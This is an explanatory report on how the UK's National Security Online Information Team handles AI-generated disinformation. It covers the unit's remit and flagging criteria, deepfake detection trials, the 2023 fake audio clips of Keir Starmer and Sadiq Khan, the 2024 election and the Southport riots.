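# How the UK's National Security Online Information Team has handled AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes

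## What the unit is and how it acts on AI-generated content

The National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) is a unit of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff study public social media for false information that could endanger national security or public safety in the UK. They warn social media companies about what they see spreading and sometimes ask a company to review particular posts, but they cannot order a post's removal. The unit was called the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU) until October 2023, when it was given its current name and a new remit that covered AI-generated fakes.

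The UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* (9 June 2023) defines disinformation as false or manipulated information that someone deliberately creates and spreads to deceive, either to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain. It defines misinformation as false information that people spread inadvertently. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to misrepresent a person or thing, which is close to the wording in DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology* (2026). The same deepfake can be disinformation when someone fakes a recording of a politician and posts it to deceive, and misinformation when a voter who believes the recording reposts it.

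### Origin and remit

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set up the unit in 2019, according to the government's own fact sheet. Some accounts give a later date, including Trendall (2024), who places its creation in the early days of the Covid crisis in *Minister rebuffs concern about rebranded anti-disinformation unit*. The confusion is understandable, since the Culture Secretary explained the unit's work to a select committee only in April 2020. The unit moved to the newly created DSIT when departments were reorganised in February 2023.

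Sources also differ on the month of the renaming. Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024) gives November 2023. DSIT ministers have repeatedly told Parliament it was October, most recently in an answer of 12 September 2025 reproduced in *National Security Online Information Team* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. This report therefore uses October. Fake audio clips of Keir Starmer and Sadiq Khan spread online that same autumn.

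In a written answer of 14 March 2024, Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, said the team's new remit was to tackle the greatest national security risks from misinformation and disinformation. The risks he named were foreign states, elections, and "the use of AI and deepfakes" (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2024).

Only the last of those was new. In March 2023, before the renaming, the minister Paul Scully had already listed elections among the unit's subjects, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). The unit was also already focused mainly on foreign states. By the government's count, state-backed disinformation accounted for over 95% of the posts and narratives the unit had referred to platforms since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Later descriptions of the unit omit public health, which the 2023 fact sheet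 listed alongside public safety and national security.

By March 2025, the official description of the unit's remit no longer mentioned AI or deepfakes. An answer from that month, on Parallel Parliament, gives the remit as identifying and understanding "information threats" to national security and public safety. Probably only the wording changed, because a fake recording that threatened an election would still fit. But the plainest official statement tying the unit to deepfakes now comes from a government that left office in July 2024.

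No statute created the unit. Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025) records that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, was asked in October 2025 for the statutory basis of the unit's work. He named none, and replied that DSIT ministers keep its remit under review and answer to Parliament for it. The department does cite data protection law for its handling of personal data, reasoning that addressing online disinformation is one of its functions.

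### From monitoring to flagging

Ministers first agree which subjects the unit will cover. Analysts then look at public posts in bulk for narratives, meaning claims or storylines that many accounts repeat, and for signs that someone is artificially manipulating the conversation. DSIT's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), the unit's privacy notice, describes this as aggregated analysis "using internal and external tools", and a contractor, Crisp Thinking, helps with it. Analysts may not look at private messages. The unit's internal policy, which the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained and described in its *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024), also forbids them to single out individuals for repeated monitoring. They must search for content instead of people, and they need ministers' agreement before they follow a narrative over a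 sustained period.

The unit then judges harm. Narayan told MPs on 14 April 2026 that it acts only on threats to public safety or national security (transcribed in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). DSIT is concerned with how the material affects UK audiences, whoever is behind it. A false claim that only damages a politician's reputation would presumably not qualify, though nobody has published an account of how analysts make that distinction.

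If a narrative passes, the unit can warn the platforms before anyone has found a rule-breaking post. Talitha Rowland, DSIT's director for security and online harms, gave the Foreign Affairs Committee the example of the disorder after the Southport killings in 2024. Staff tracked which narratives were spreading and told companies about them, including those whose services the narratives had not yet reached.

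Flagging is narrower. The UK government's fact sheet sets two conditions, and a post must meet both:

- it poses a demonstrable risk to public health, public safety or national security;
- the unit assesses that it breaks the platform's own terms of service.

The unit then sends the company a link, and the company decides whether to act. Big Brother Watch paraphrases the internal policy more loosely, as covering content that is harmful, breaks the terms, or represents an emerging threat. If the policy itself uses "or", staff have more latitude than the public version suggests. In 2026, Narayan said that the unit flags content that does not comply with platforms' terms, which is closer to the fact sheet.

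Neither condition depends on whether AI made the content. The unit handles a deepfake the same way as a false written post, and it should not refer a clip that is obviously synthetic but threatens nobody. A fake can also be dangerous and still fail the second condition because the platform's rules allow it. Rowland told MPs that some companies' terms are more expansive than others and that some services had changed theirs in the previous couple of years. One platform could therefore remove a fake recording while another labels it and a third leaves it up unlabelled, even if the unit treated all three the same way. The regulator Ofcom separately enforces platforms' legal duties under the Online Safety Act.

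The unit also does not refer content from journalists, politicians or political parties, which limits what it can do about political fakes. The rule applies according to who posted the content, regardless of who appears in it. Read literally, it would stop staff from flagging an MP's repost of a fake clip of a rival, but they could still flag the same clip on an ordinary voter's account. A prominent repost may well be the one that does the damage, but a government unit that reported opposition politicians' posts to platforms would be hard to defend in an election year.

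DSIT rarely flags content to social media companies. It made 180 referrals in 2024, an average of 15 a month, with ten in June, at the height of the general election campaign. These figures come from *Decision notice* (2025), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. They don't show how many referrals involved AI-generated material.

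### The Faculty monitoring platform

DSIT also has software that monitors online content at scale. In October 2021 DCMS sought approval to spend £8.4 million from a Treasury fund on a system that would let departments share and analyse data about disinformation. According to DCMS's *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021), monitoring and analysis were scattered across departments and agencies, and the project was meant to give them a common picture. The project produced a prototype, the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform. It collects public posts so that analysts can identify narratives, study the behaviour that amplifies them and spot artificial manipulation, as DSIT's *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023) sets out.

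The London company Faculty built much of the platform under several contracts, which began under DCMS. The contract that attracted attention was worth £2,344,378 and ran from 20 February 2024 to 20 February 2025. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, lists its purpose as developing the platform further, keeping it running, hosting the data and managing computing costs. DSIT published the notice in November 2024, more than eight months after the contract started.

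Neither the notice nor DSIT's description of the platform mentions deepfakes. The claim that the software can detect them comes from a Telegraph article by Sarah Knapton, excerpted by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group. Knapton's list of functions (searching for foreign interference, detecting deepfakes, analysing social media narratives) closely resembles the sales text in Faculty's *Cloud Data Science & AI*, an entry in the government's online catalogue of suppliers. That entry describes what Faculty can build for any public body, so it is weak evidence of what DSIT bought. According to the public record, the platform tracks what people say and how it spreads. An analyst could use it to follow the spread of a fake clip, but would need something else to establish that the clip was fake.

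The unit almost certainly uses the platform, although this is not official. Big Brother Watch's *Whitehall’s disinformation squad to use AI to identify “problematic” social media posts* (2025) treats it as the unit's tool, and the 2021 business case presented the project as extra capacity for work that the CDU then led. DSIT describes the platform as serving "multiple teams across the UK Government" without listing them, and the unit's privacy notice does not mention it. The platform's performance is harder to judge because DSIT, in its freedom of information response *The Counter Disinformation Data Project* (2024), withheld in full the two documents most likely to explain how it works, a discovery report and a product operating model.

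DSIT has since bought other software of this kind. Its £72,000 contract with the French firm Storyzy for "disinformation analysis software" ran from July 2025 to June 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The contract notice does not identify the team that would use it.

### Testing tools that detect fakes

The government's work on detection itself began towards the end of 2023, when a Home Office official approached the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), which connects government and police with technology firms, about a public competition. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, supported it. The organisers released five problem statements in May 2024. Teams then had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic files to train and test their tools. They submitted seventeen entries, and six teams demonstrated their tools to more than 200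 officials on 17 July 2024, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). Rowland gave one of the keynote speeches. The event took place thirteen days after the general election, too late for the work to help with it.

Four of the six entries went on to benchmark tests and user trials, for uses that included child abuse material, disinformation and audio. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* gives no detection rates for any of them, but it does offer lessons about data. Carefully selected files were very important to progress, and the organisers concluded that a dataset closer to real operational conditions would have helped. A follow-up project on a government detection tool called EVITA (evaluating video, text and audio) therefore put quality ahead of volume, and produced a reusable "gold standard"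 test set and a repeatable evaluation method.

The worry about unrealistic data is well founded. NIST's *GenAI*, from the US standards agency, reports that detectors' performance falls by 45–50% when they move from academic tests to operational use. DSIT commissioned a study of the detection market from the consultancy PUBLIC in late 2024. When the department published it in March 2026, it said detection technology was still in its "early stages". According to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, the problems the study identified included doubts about reliability, a shortage of representative training data, and accuracy figures that buyers cannot compare because vendors measure different things on different datasets.

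On 5 February 2026, the Home Office, DSIT and other partners announced an evaluation framework meant to fix that last problem. They plan to test competing detectors on the same realistic material, covering sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and use the findings to set expectations for industry. Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, listed the criteria in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). They include accuracy, false-positive and false-negative rates, resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the detectors, and ease of use in high-volume investigations.

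For anyone monitoring social media, a detector's false-positive rate may matter most. Suppose one clip in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Out of 100,000 clips, it would flag 90 fakes and 4,995 genuine ones, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. It could still help an analyst who already had a suspicious clip, but it would be nearly useless for scanning a whole platform, and dangerous if anyone sent its output to a company as a list of fakes without checking it first.

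The announcement followed a second Deepfake Detection Challenge in January 2026, which the government funded and Microsoft hosted over four days. More than 350 participants, including Interpol, had to distinguish real, fake and partly altered media under time pressure. Election security was one of the scenarios, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. On 19 February 2026, the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* still described the framework's results as forthcoming.

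Both pages justify the effort with the figure of eight million deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. This figure warrants some caution, because the earlier government case study on the first challenge gave it as a projection for 2025. By early February 2026 it was presented as an estimate of what had happened, and two weeks later as fact. No source was given at any stage.

None of these accounts names the unit as a user of any detector. The connection is organisational, in that DSIT is a partner in the work and Rowland, who spoke at the 2024 showcase, is also the official who answered MPs' questions about the unit. Phillips described the framework as serving government and law enforcement, which would include the unit. The unit is therefore a plausible customer for these tools, but present evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

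### The dispute over secrecy and free speech

The dispute over the unit began before its remit included deepfakes. In January 2023 Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, a report based on people's requests for the data government held on them. It found that counter-disinformation units had collected lawful criticism of government policy from MPs, academics, journalists and others, and had circulated it in "disinformation reports". The finding covered more than one unit, including the Rapid Response Unit, a Cabinet Office media-monitoring team that closed in August 2022, so not every entry came from the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), as the National Security Online Information Team was then called.

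Ministers answered that the CDU had never monitored individuals and did not monitor political debate. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, told the Lords in February 2024 that it was "categorically false" that the unit's purpose included going after the government's political opponents, as Trendall reported. These replies were about the unit's purpose and targets, while the complaint was about what ended up in its files. Both can be true, because an analyst who searches for a narrative about vaccines, without targeting anyone, will still pick up an MP's post on vaccines. The government accepted that names and account handles could enter its material incidentally. The accounts do conflict on one point, since press reports said the unit flagged politicians' posts for removal and the government's position is that it refers no content from politicians.

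The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, looked into the matter after a Telegraph article of June 2023 and closed the case that August. The ICO noted in a letter (2023) that DSIT had a privacy notice, an impact assessment and a compliance policy in place. Its decision relied on information DSIT had supplied, and it resolved a data protection question but not the free speech argument.

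Big Brother Watch reported in June 2024 that the number of flags to platforms had fallen by 95% since its investigation, and claimed credit for the fall. The fading of the pandemic must also have contributed. The group still objects in principle that platforms' terms prohibit a good deal of legal speech, so a government that asks companies to enforce those terms can help remove speech it could not ban. The government replies that the company always makes the decision. The strength of that reply depends on how freely companies refuse, and there are no published figures on refusals.

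Who should oversee the unit is also in dispute. Peers asked in 2024 why the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, could not do so. Camrose replied that ministers scrutinise the unit and answer to Parliament, and was reluctant to promise a standing report. In the freedom of information dispute that produced the 2024 referral figures, DSIT argued that disclosing details of its monitoring would show hostile states which topics and platforms it watches and help them evade it. It also feared that platforms would cooperate less. The ICO read the disputed document, a Crisp Thinking report on suspected foreign interference around the 2024 election, and agreed that DSIT could keep parts of it secret. By then, though, DSIT had released the rest of the report, after first saying that it could not safely release any of it. It had also released the June referral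 figure, which it had originally withheld on national security grounds.

On 14 April 2026, Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP who had dealt with the CDU as a minister, asked how many times the team had flagged content in the past year and what proportion the platforms had removed. Narayan declined to say, saying that an answer would reveal the team's capacity to malicious actors. Yet DSIT had released that kind of annual total, 180 for 2024, in January 2025. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said it was "a little difficult in those circumstances to hold you to account". Narayan said the team had generally found platforms' engagement satisfactory, and offered to write to the committee and brief it regularly, as far as possible without compromising the team's objectives.

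## The fake audio clips of Keir Starmer and Sadiq Khan in 2023

In autumn 2023, fake recordings of two Labour politicians spread widely on social media within five weeks of each other. They imitated Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London. Both sounded like secretly recorded private conversations. The unit took on its new name and its deepfake remit at about the same time, so these are the first prominent cases in which it might have acted on fake political audio.

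### The Starmer clips

On Sunday 8 October 2023, the opening day of Labour's conference in Liverpool, a pseudonymous account on X posted a 25-second recording in which a voice like Starmer's swears at someone over a tablet. The poster said it was the Labour leader abusing a member of his staff, and that a sound engineer had vouched for it. According to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, the same account also posted a recording in which the speaker complains that a Liverpool resident called him a Tory and says he hates the city. The staff clip got most of the attention that week, but the Liverpool clip has lasted longer.

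The account had a poor record. In August its owner claimed to have interviewed Starmer and heard him support the death penalty for the worst crimes, but Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023) found no evidence of any interview. The owner also posted an apparent photograph of a BBC News report on the subject, but the channel was discussing chess at the time shown in the image. In another post, since deleted, the owner supported using smear tactics against people who used them. The Ferret thought the clips were probably meant as comedy, because the poster had shared comments suggesting that they were artificial.

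The staff clip had more than 1.4 million views on X when The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* covered it, and more than 1.5 million by 11 October. These counts include views by people who already knew the clip was fake, so they don't show how many people it fooled. It did fool some people, including a national journalist who shared it as real, according to Byline Times' *We've Only Seen the Tip of the Iceberg* (2023). George Galloway, a former MP who led the Workers Party, also promoted the audio.

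Two Conservative MPs called the Starmer clip a fake on the day it appeared, although their party was about 17 points behind Labour in the polls. Simon Clarke told people to ignore it. Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, asked them not to forward it and mentioned the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a cross-government group that has worked since November 2022 to protect UK democracy from foreign interference. British officials were already nervous about fake audio. Days earlier, just before Slovakia's election, someone had published a fake recording of a party leader and a journalist plotting to rig the vote.

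The technical evidence was weaker than these warnings implied. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, put the likelihood of manipulation at 75%, which, taken at face value, leaves a one-in-four chance that nobody had manipulated the recording. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, told The Record that the company gives probabilities because it doesn't have the "ground truth", meaning independent knowledge of how the file was made. The company had also tested a copy of a copy, and each re-encoding can remove fine detail, including the traces that detectors look for. Colman believed that the creator had added background noise to evade detection, and said that the company's system allowed for this.

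Other analysts disagreed about whether the clip was real. Mike Russell, an audio producer whom Full Fact consulted, found none of the glitches that AI tools often leave, and some of his tests suggested that the recording was real. But he also made a very realistic clone of Starmer's voice, which showed that the absence of glitches proved little. Byline Times reported that one website's check gave a probability of over 90% that the voice was human. But Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, told The Ferret that the speaker's tone stayed flat while his words grew angrier, a common weakness of cloned speech. Full Fact concluded that it had no evidence the clip was genuine, but could not tell whether someone had used AI, edited real speech or hired an impersonator.

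The Record made the firmest claim, saying it understood that a British government analysis had confirmed the clip was fake. It did not name the team or describe the method. Full Fact asked Tugendhat what his own assessment was based on and got no reply. The unit could have done the analysis, but so could another part of government with more expertise in audio, or several teams together, so there is no good reason to credit the unit. The clip was still almost certainly fake. The best public reasons for thinking so are the account's history, the denials from Labour sources and the support Starmer's opponents gave those denials.

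That week, Politico's *Keir Starmer suffers UK politics' first deepfake moment* (2023) reported that Paul Scully, the minister responsible for disinformation, had highlighted the work of the unit, which the press still called the CDU. He had done so in a June letter to the Labour MP Darren Jones, who was worried about AI-generated disinformation at elections. Scully wrote that the CDU responded to "periods of acute disinformation risk" alongside the taskforce and the election cell, a temporary group that pools departments' reports during elections. Parallel Parliament's *Misinformation* (2023) records that he used the same phrase in May, when an MP asked about the risk of deepfakes to general elections. Both remarks predate the clip, so they are not evidence that the CDU did anything about it. Politico added that ministers had tried to distance themselves from the CDU after bad press, and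 that all three groups concentrated on foreign actors. The government's own statement that week promised to protect elections but did not name any team.

Labour officials asked X to take the staff clip down. X ignored them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry* (2024). The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024) gives a slightly different account, in which X refused because it could not prove the recording was fake. X's rules banned deceptive synthetic media but allowed the company to leave a post alone if it could not reliably determine whether someone had altered it.

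That exception would have made the clip difficult for the unit too, since it flags posts that it believes break a platform's rules. A referral to X would probably have needed better proof than a 75% score and a handful of experts who disagreed. If the government did confirm that the clip was fake, its analysis was the evidence most likely to persuade X, but there is no public record that anyone gave it to the company. The clip also circulated on Facebook, but Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only faked video at the time, as The Record pointed out about the Slovak recording.

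The Liverpool clip spread again days before the general election of July 2024, when Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, told his followers that it was AI-generated, as Check Your Fact's *No, Audio Does Not Show Keir Starmer Disparaging Liverpool* (2024) reported. In September 2025, when Starmer was prime minister and Labour was about to meet in Liverpool again, one post of the clip on X drew more than 270,000 views and another on TikTok more than 240,000, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025). Almost two years after the clip first appeared, the charity still could not establish how it was made.

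### The Khan clip

A large pro-Palestinian march took place in London on Armistice Day, Saturday 11 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called the march disrespectful, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, had called for it to be cancelled. Two days earlier, a TikTok account named HJB News had posted a recording in which a voice like Khan's sides with the marchers.

In the fake Khan audio, the voice dismisses Remembrance weekend with an expletive and says the "one-million-man" march matters more. It boasts that he controls the Metropolitan Police, asks why Remembrance events can't move to the following weekend, and calls a meeting between the prime minister and the police commissioner a waste of time. Whoever wrote the script had followed that week's news closely. Some reports describe two clips, but Full Fact (2024) treats the extracts as parts of one longer recording,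 which opens with the speaker saying the conversation is private.

BBC reporter Marianna Spring later traced the audio to the account HJB News and found no earlier copy, which made it likely that the account had also created it. The BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder* reports that the man behind the account, who gave only the name Henry, denied making the clip but would not discuss why he had been the first to post it. He told Spring that he published "news that could be real with a sense of humour". The account also carried anti-immigration and racist material. None of the coverage links the recording to a foreign state.

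By Friday 10 November, several accounts were sharing the Khan clip on Facebook and X, and far-right groups were helping it spread. One of the larger accounts was Little Boats, which had more than 58,000 followers on X. Jeremy Davis, who runs the account, later apologised to Khan for the mistake but said he still suspected the mayor of holding similar views. Khan said the voice sounded a lot like his. The reports don't give a total view count, so the clip's reach can't be reliably compared with that of the Starmer clip.

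Officials responded while the Khan clip was still spreading. Khan's office called it fake and said police and counter-terrorism specialists were investigating, according to Full Fact's *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for 'Remembrance weekend'*. Tugendhat again asked people not to share it. According to the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*, the Metropolitan Police described the clip as "artificial audio" and announced, after specialist officers reviewed it, that it "does not constitute a criminal offence". The BBC later dated that announcement to 11 November, the day of the march. HJB News replied on X that the decision was a relief. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, says legal advice contradicted the police view.

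The police did not explain how they knew the audio was artificial, and their review was about whether anyone had committed a crime. Full Fact's published reasons for judging it fake were mostly about language. The speaker pauses for a long time between "one-million-man" and "Palestinian march", and one sentence runs into another in a way that makes no sense. Khan had also posted warmly about the Remembrance commemorations. Full Fact does not quote scores from AI detection tools because it has found that the tools don't work consistently.

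The police had deployed almost 2,000 officers across central London for the weekend and warned of clashes with far-right groups. Clashes followed, and police arrested some 120 people, mostly far-right counter-protesters, according to The Independent's *Fake audio clips nearly caused 'serious disorder', says Sadiq Khan*. Months later Khan told the BBC that "we almost had serious disorder" and that the clip had inflamed the situation.

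His claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Less than two days before the march, the clip reached people who were already angry about it and gave them another reason to be. However, the row between ministers and the police was already national news, and far-right groups had their own reasons to turn out. Nobody has published evidence, such as messages between counter-protesters or statements from those arrested, that the recording brought anyone to central London.

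Khan also complained that social media companies had not contacted him or the authorities while the clip was going viral. TikTok said it had spoken to his office and the police that November about its approach and how to report similar problems directly. It told the BBC that it bans and removes synthetic media showing "any real private figure", a wording that does not seem to cover the Mayor of London. X and Instagram did not answer the BBC's questions. An extract of the recording was back on TikTok by 2 April 2024, a month before Khan stood for re-election. The caption called his supposed words a sackable offence, and some people sharing it on Facebook urged voters to remove him in May.

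### DSIT's replies and the unit's role

DSIT first addressed the Khan clip in Parliament on 15 November 2023, when the Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill raised it in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023). Saqib Bhatti, newly appointed as a DSIT minister, said he shared her concern and brought up the Starmer audio himself. He said the government was working with media organisations and platforms and "looking at this closely with the defending democracy taskforce". Earlier in the session, he had said that DSIT would work with platforms to ensure they could find and remove deepfakes that broke their terms of service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Saqib Bhatti* (2023). He did not mention the National Security Online Information Team, although the work he described is close to its job.

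Two days after Armistice Day, a peer asked what the government was doing about the creation and spread of fake audio. Viscount Camrose's written answer of 27 November was mainly about fraud (Parallel Parliament's *Audio Recordings* (2023)). He described platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act, which would treat AI-generated content much like any other, and a planned voluntary charter on online fraud. He did not mention Khan, Starmer, elections or the unit. A week later in the Lords, he called deepfakes at elections an "extremely urgent" matter and again pointed to the taskforce (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

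Khan renewed his call for new laws in February 2024, saying that a deepfake could decide a close election or referendum. A DSIT spokesperson told The Press and Journal about the taskforce, the Online Safety Act and the rule that certain digital campaign material must show who is promoting it. None of these measures offered a quick way to deal with a clip already spreading from an anonymous account. The spokesperson did not mention the unit's ability to warn platforms, which came closer to doing so.

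There is no public record that the unit flagged either clip to a platform, but it may have done so, since DSIT does not publish a list of its referrals. The unit could also have warned companies about the recordings without flagging a particular post. Under its published criteria, the Khan clip was the stronger candidate for referral because it posed an obvious risk to public safety on a specific date and in a specific place. The Starmer clip mainly threatened his reputation, and a general election was still months away. The unit's rule against referring politicians' content would presumably also have prevented it from referring Galloway's posts.

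MPs from a rival party called the Starmer clip fake within hours, but it was still gaining views on X the next day. The response to the Khan clip was slower. Khan's office and the police had responded publicly by the day after HJB News posted its recording, which was quick by most standards but left only a day to reach people before the march.

Officials were more open about the Khan clip. The police called it artificial on the record and Khan himself denied it, whereas the government's analysis of the Starmer audio became public only through an unattributed report. The technical evidence did not justify greater confidence about the Khan clip. Specialists had tested the Starmer clip more thoroughly in public, but their results conflicted, which gave X a reason to leave it up.

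## The 2024 general election, the Southport riots and the plan for a national centre

### What ministers expected from generative AI

Months before the Starmer and Khan clips appeared, an MP asked DSIT how it assessed the risk of deepfake audio, photographs and video to future general elections. Paul Scully's reply of 22 May 2023, published on Parallel Parliament, contained no assessment. He said the government met platforms regularly to learn how they handled manipulated media and to encourage them to keep their rules fit for purpose. He added that a new foreign interference offence would oblige platforms to act against manipulated content aimed at UK elections.

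Baroness Scott of Bybrook, answering for the department that runs elections policy, said more bluntly that July that the unit worked with the major platforms "to encourage them to swiftly remove disinformation" (Parallel Parliament, *Elections*, 2023). Ministers now put more emphasis on each company's freedom to decide whether to remove content.

In an October 2023 discussion paper, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, the government judged that generative AI would more likely amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones, while making some threats much faster and larger. That December, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs that the technology had made it easier to produce sophisticated misleading content and "amplifies an existing risk", according to LBC's *‘Robust mechanisms’ will fight AI deepfakes before election, minister says*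 (2023).

Asked whether "robust mechanisms" against AI disinformation would be in place by the next general election, Donelan said, "Absolutely, yes." She had in mind watermarks that identify AI-generated content and software that detects it, both developed with technology companies. She said the security minister and the Defending Democracy Taskforce led the work, and that DSIT had "a seat at the table".

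The government was still working on both tools two years after that election. As of February 2026, it had published no results from its programme for testing detectors. In April 2026 the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he expected a taskforce on labelling AI content to produce an interim report by the autumn. DSIT still described the taskforce as "forthcoming" in a written answer on 5 June about AI-generated anti-immigration content from overseas.

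In its June answer to a written parliamentary question, DSIT described the risk much as Donelan had, saying AI tools "may make it easier to produce misleading content that damages public trust". It did not mention the unit, but said its contact with platforms could cover coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts disguise who is behind them, if this threatened social cohesion and might lead to real harm.

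DSIT had been more direct on 3 June 2025, when it told a peer that the unit's work covers "risks arising from the use of AI and deepfakes", alongside elections and foreign states, according to Parallel Parliament. An answer that March had left deepfakes out of the remit, but the June wording shows that the Labour government still included them.

### The election cell and the 2024 campaign

The Defending Democracy Taskforce is a permanent forum where ministers, departments, police and intelligence agencies share what they know. The departments in it have separate responsibilities, which Narayan set out for the Foreign Affairs Committee:

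| Department | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| DSIT, until the July 2026 reorganisation | Disinformation policy and effects on UK audiences, whoever is behind the material |
| Home Office | State threats and the foreign interference offence |
| Foreign Office | Foreign states' activity at its source |
| Housing and local government ministry | Elections policy |

The Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, run by the housing ministry and the Cabinet Office, does the practical planning. It works all year, partly by rehearsing hypothetical incidents with officials. For the legal election period, roughly six weeks, it also convenes the election cell. Each department reports to the cell on its own subject, and the cell combines the reports into one agreed account and decides whether anyone needs to act. Talitha Rowland, the DSIT director, said her department reported on risks to the domestic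 information environment. The National Security Online Information Team works on those risks, so its analysts probably supply much of the material.

Narayan said officials could then pass information to platforms so that the companies would act quickly, or take the matter to the taskforce, where police and intelligence agencies might decide to issue guidance to politicians and the public.

In the Lords on 8 May 2024, Viscount Stansgate asked what Ofcom would do if a deepfake appeared at the height of the campaign. Viscount Camrose replied that the cell would handle it through "rapid operational rebuttal and other responses", and that the government would not necessarily turn to Ofcom until afterwards because events would move too fast (Parallel Parliament (2024)). This makes sense because Ofcom checks whether companies have adequate systems for dealing with illegal content and does not rule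 on individual posts.

During a campaign, ministers are also candidates, so officials could look partisan whether they publicly declared a recording of an opposition leader fake or stayed silent about it. Camrose did not say who would issue a "rebuttal" or how certain they would need to be that a recording was fake.

The cell operated during the 2024 campaign, and DSIT confirmed that October that it had coordinated responses to risks including disinformation and deepfakes (Parallel Parliament's *Campaigns* (2024)). DSIT's answer did not identify any deepfake that the cell had dealt with. The only public measure of the unit's activity during the campaign is its ten referrals to platforms in June, which may or may not have involved AI.

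During the campaign, a doctored clip made Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, appear to insult his colleague Diane Abbott in a television interview, and the old recording of Starmer supposedly disparaging Liverpool resurfaced days before the vote. The Alan Turing Institute, which tracked AI-generated material during the year's elections, counted 16 fakes that went viral in the UK campaign and found no evidence that they had affected the result. This count doesn't measure how many voters believed the fakes, and it misses any that spread in private groups. But Labour won by such a wide margin that 16 fakes would have needed an extraordinary effect to change who governed.

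Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, gave the Foreign Affairs Committee a similar view in January 2026. He said the UK had fared better than many people feared in 2016, and that the losing side had accepted the result in both 2019 and 2024. He wanted MPs to distinguish what hostile states intend from what they achieve. He also cited Alex Younger, who said on leaving MI6 in 2020 that he had seen no Russian interference in the UK that had any strategic effect. Younger made that judgement before convincing voice clones were cheap, so it is weak evidence about the effect of deepfakes.

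None of this shows that the cell or the unit kept the number of successful fakes low. Few people may have tried to spread fakes, or platforms may have removed some without prompting. Nobody outside government can tell which explanation is right, because officials have not said what they found or what they did about it.

### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024, less than four weeks after the election, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours, and riots followed in towns across England and in Belfast. Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the unit's response was the only such operation the department had made public.

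Rowland said a lot of illegal material was circulating, which was a matter for the Home Office and the police. The unit dealt with disinformation that was legal but "clearly extremely harmful". It warned companies early about narratives and flagged particular posts that seemed to break the companies' own rules. Rowland did not say how many posts the unit flagged or how many were removed, so it is unclear from this example whether the method worked.

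Neither official described the Southport material as AI-made. The Guardian did report on a widely shared AI-generated image of men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one holding a knife. But the most damaging rumour was a written claim about the suspect, including an invented name, which did not require AI. The police could say the name was wrong because they had the suspect in custody. As the Starmer clip showed, the authorities may not have such firm evidence to disprove a fake recording of a private conversation. Southport is therefore good evidence that the unit can respond during a fast-moving crisis, but only weak evidence of how it would handle a deepfake.

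Emily Thornberry, the committee's chair, asked whether anyone had promoted the Southport narratives from abroad. Rowland said the unit had seen no specific indicators of foreign interference at the time and had concentrated on reducing the immediate danger to the public. Of the 20 Telegram channels that spread the most riot content, only six were based in the UK, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). This is compatible with Rowland's account, because a channel run from abroad may belong to a foreign state, an activist or someone making money from outrage. Finding out who is behind a channel takes longer than warning a platform, and in the UK it is largely the work of other departments.

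### The case for and against a single centre

Thornberry's main example of scattered responsibility was a network of about 1,300 fake accounts, created in Iran, that posed as Scottish nationalists. The accounts stopped posting when Iran's internet went down, which exposed them. She told Narayan that two other ministers, Darren Jones and Dan Jarvis, had both named DSIT when she asked who was responsible for dealing with the network. Narayan said Ofcom was responsible for applying the Online Safety Act to such cases and the Home Office for the criminal offence. Edward Morello, another member, quoted the independent Rycroft review, which had found "no one official who could confidently explain" how the parts fitted together.

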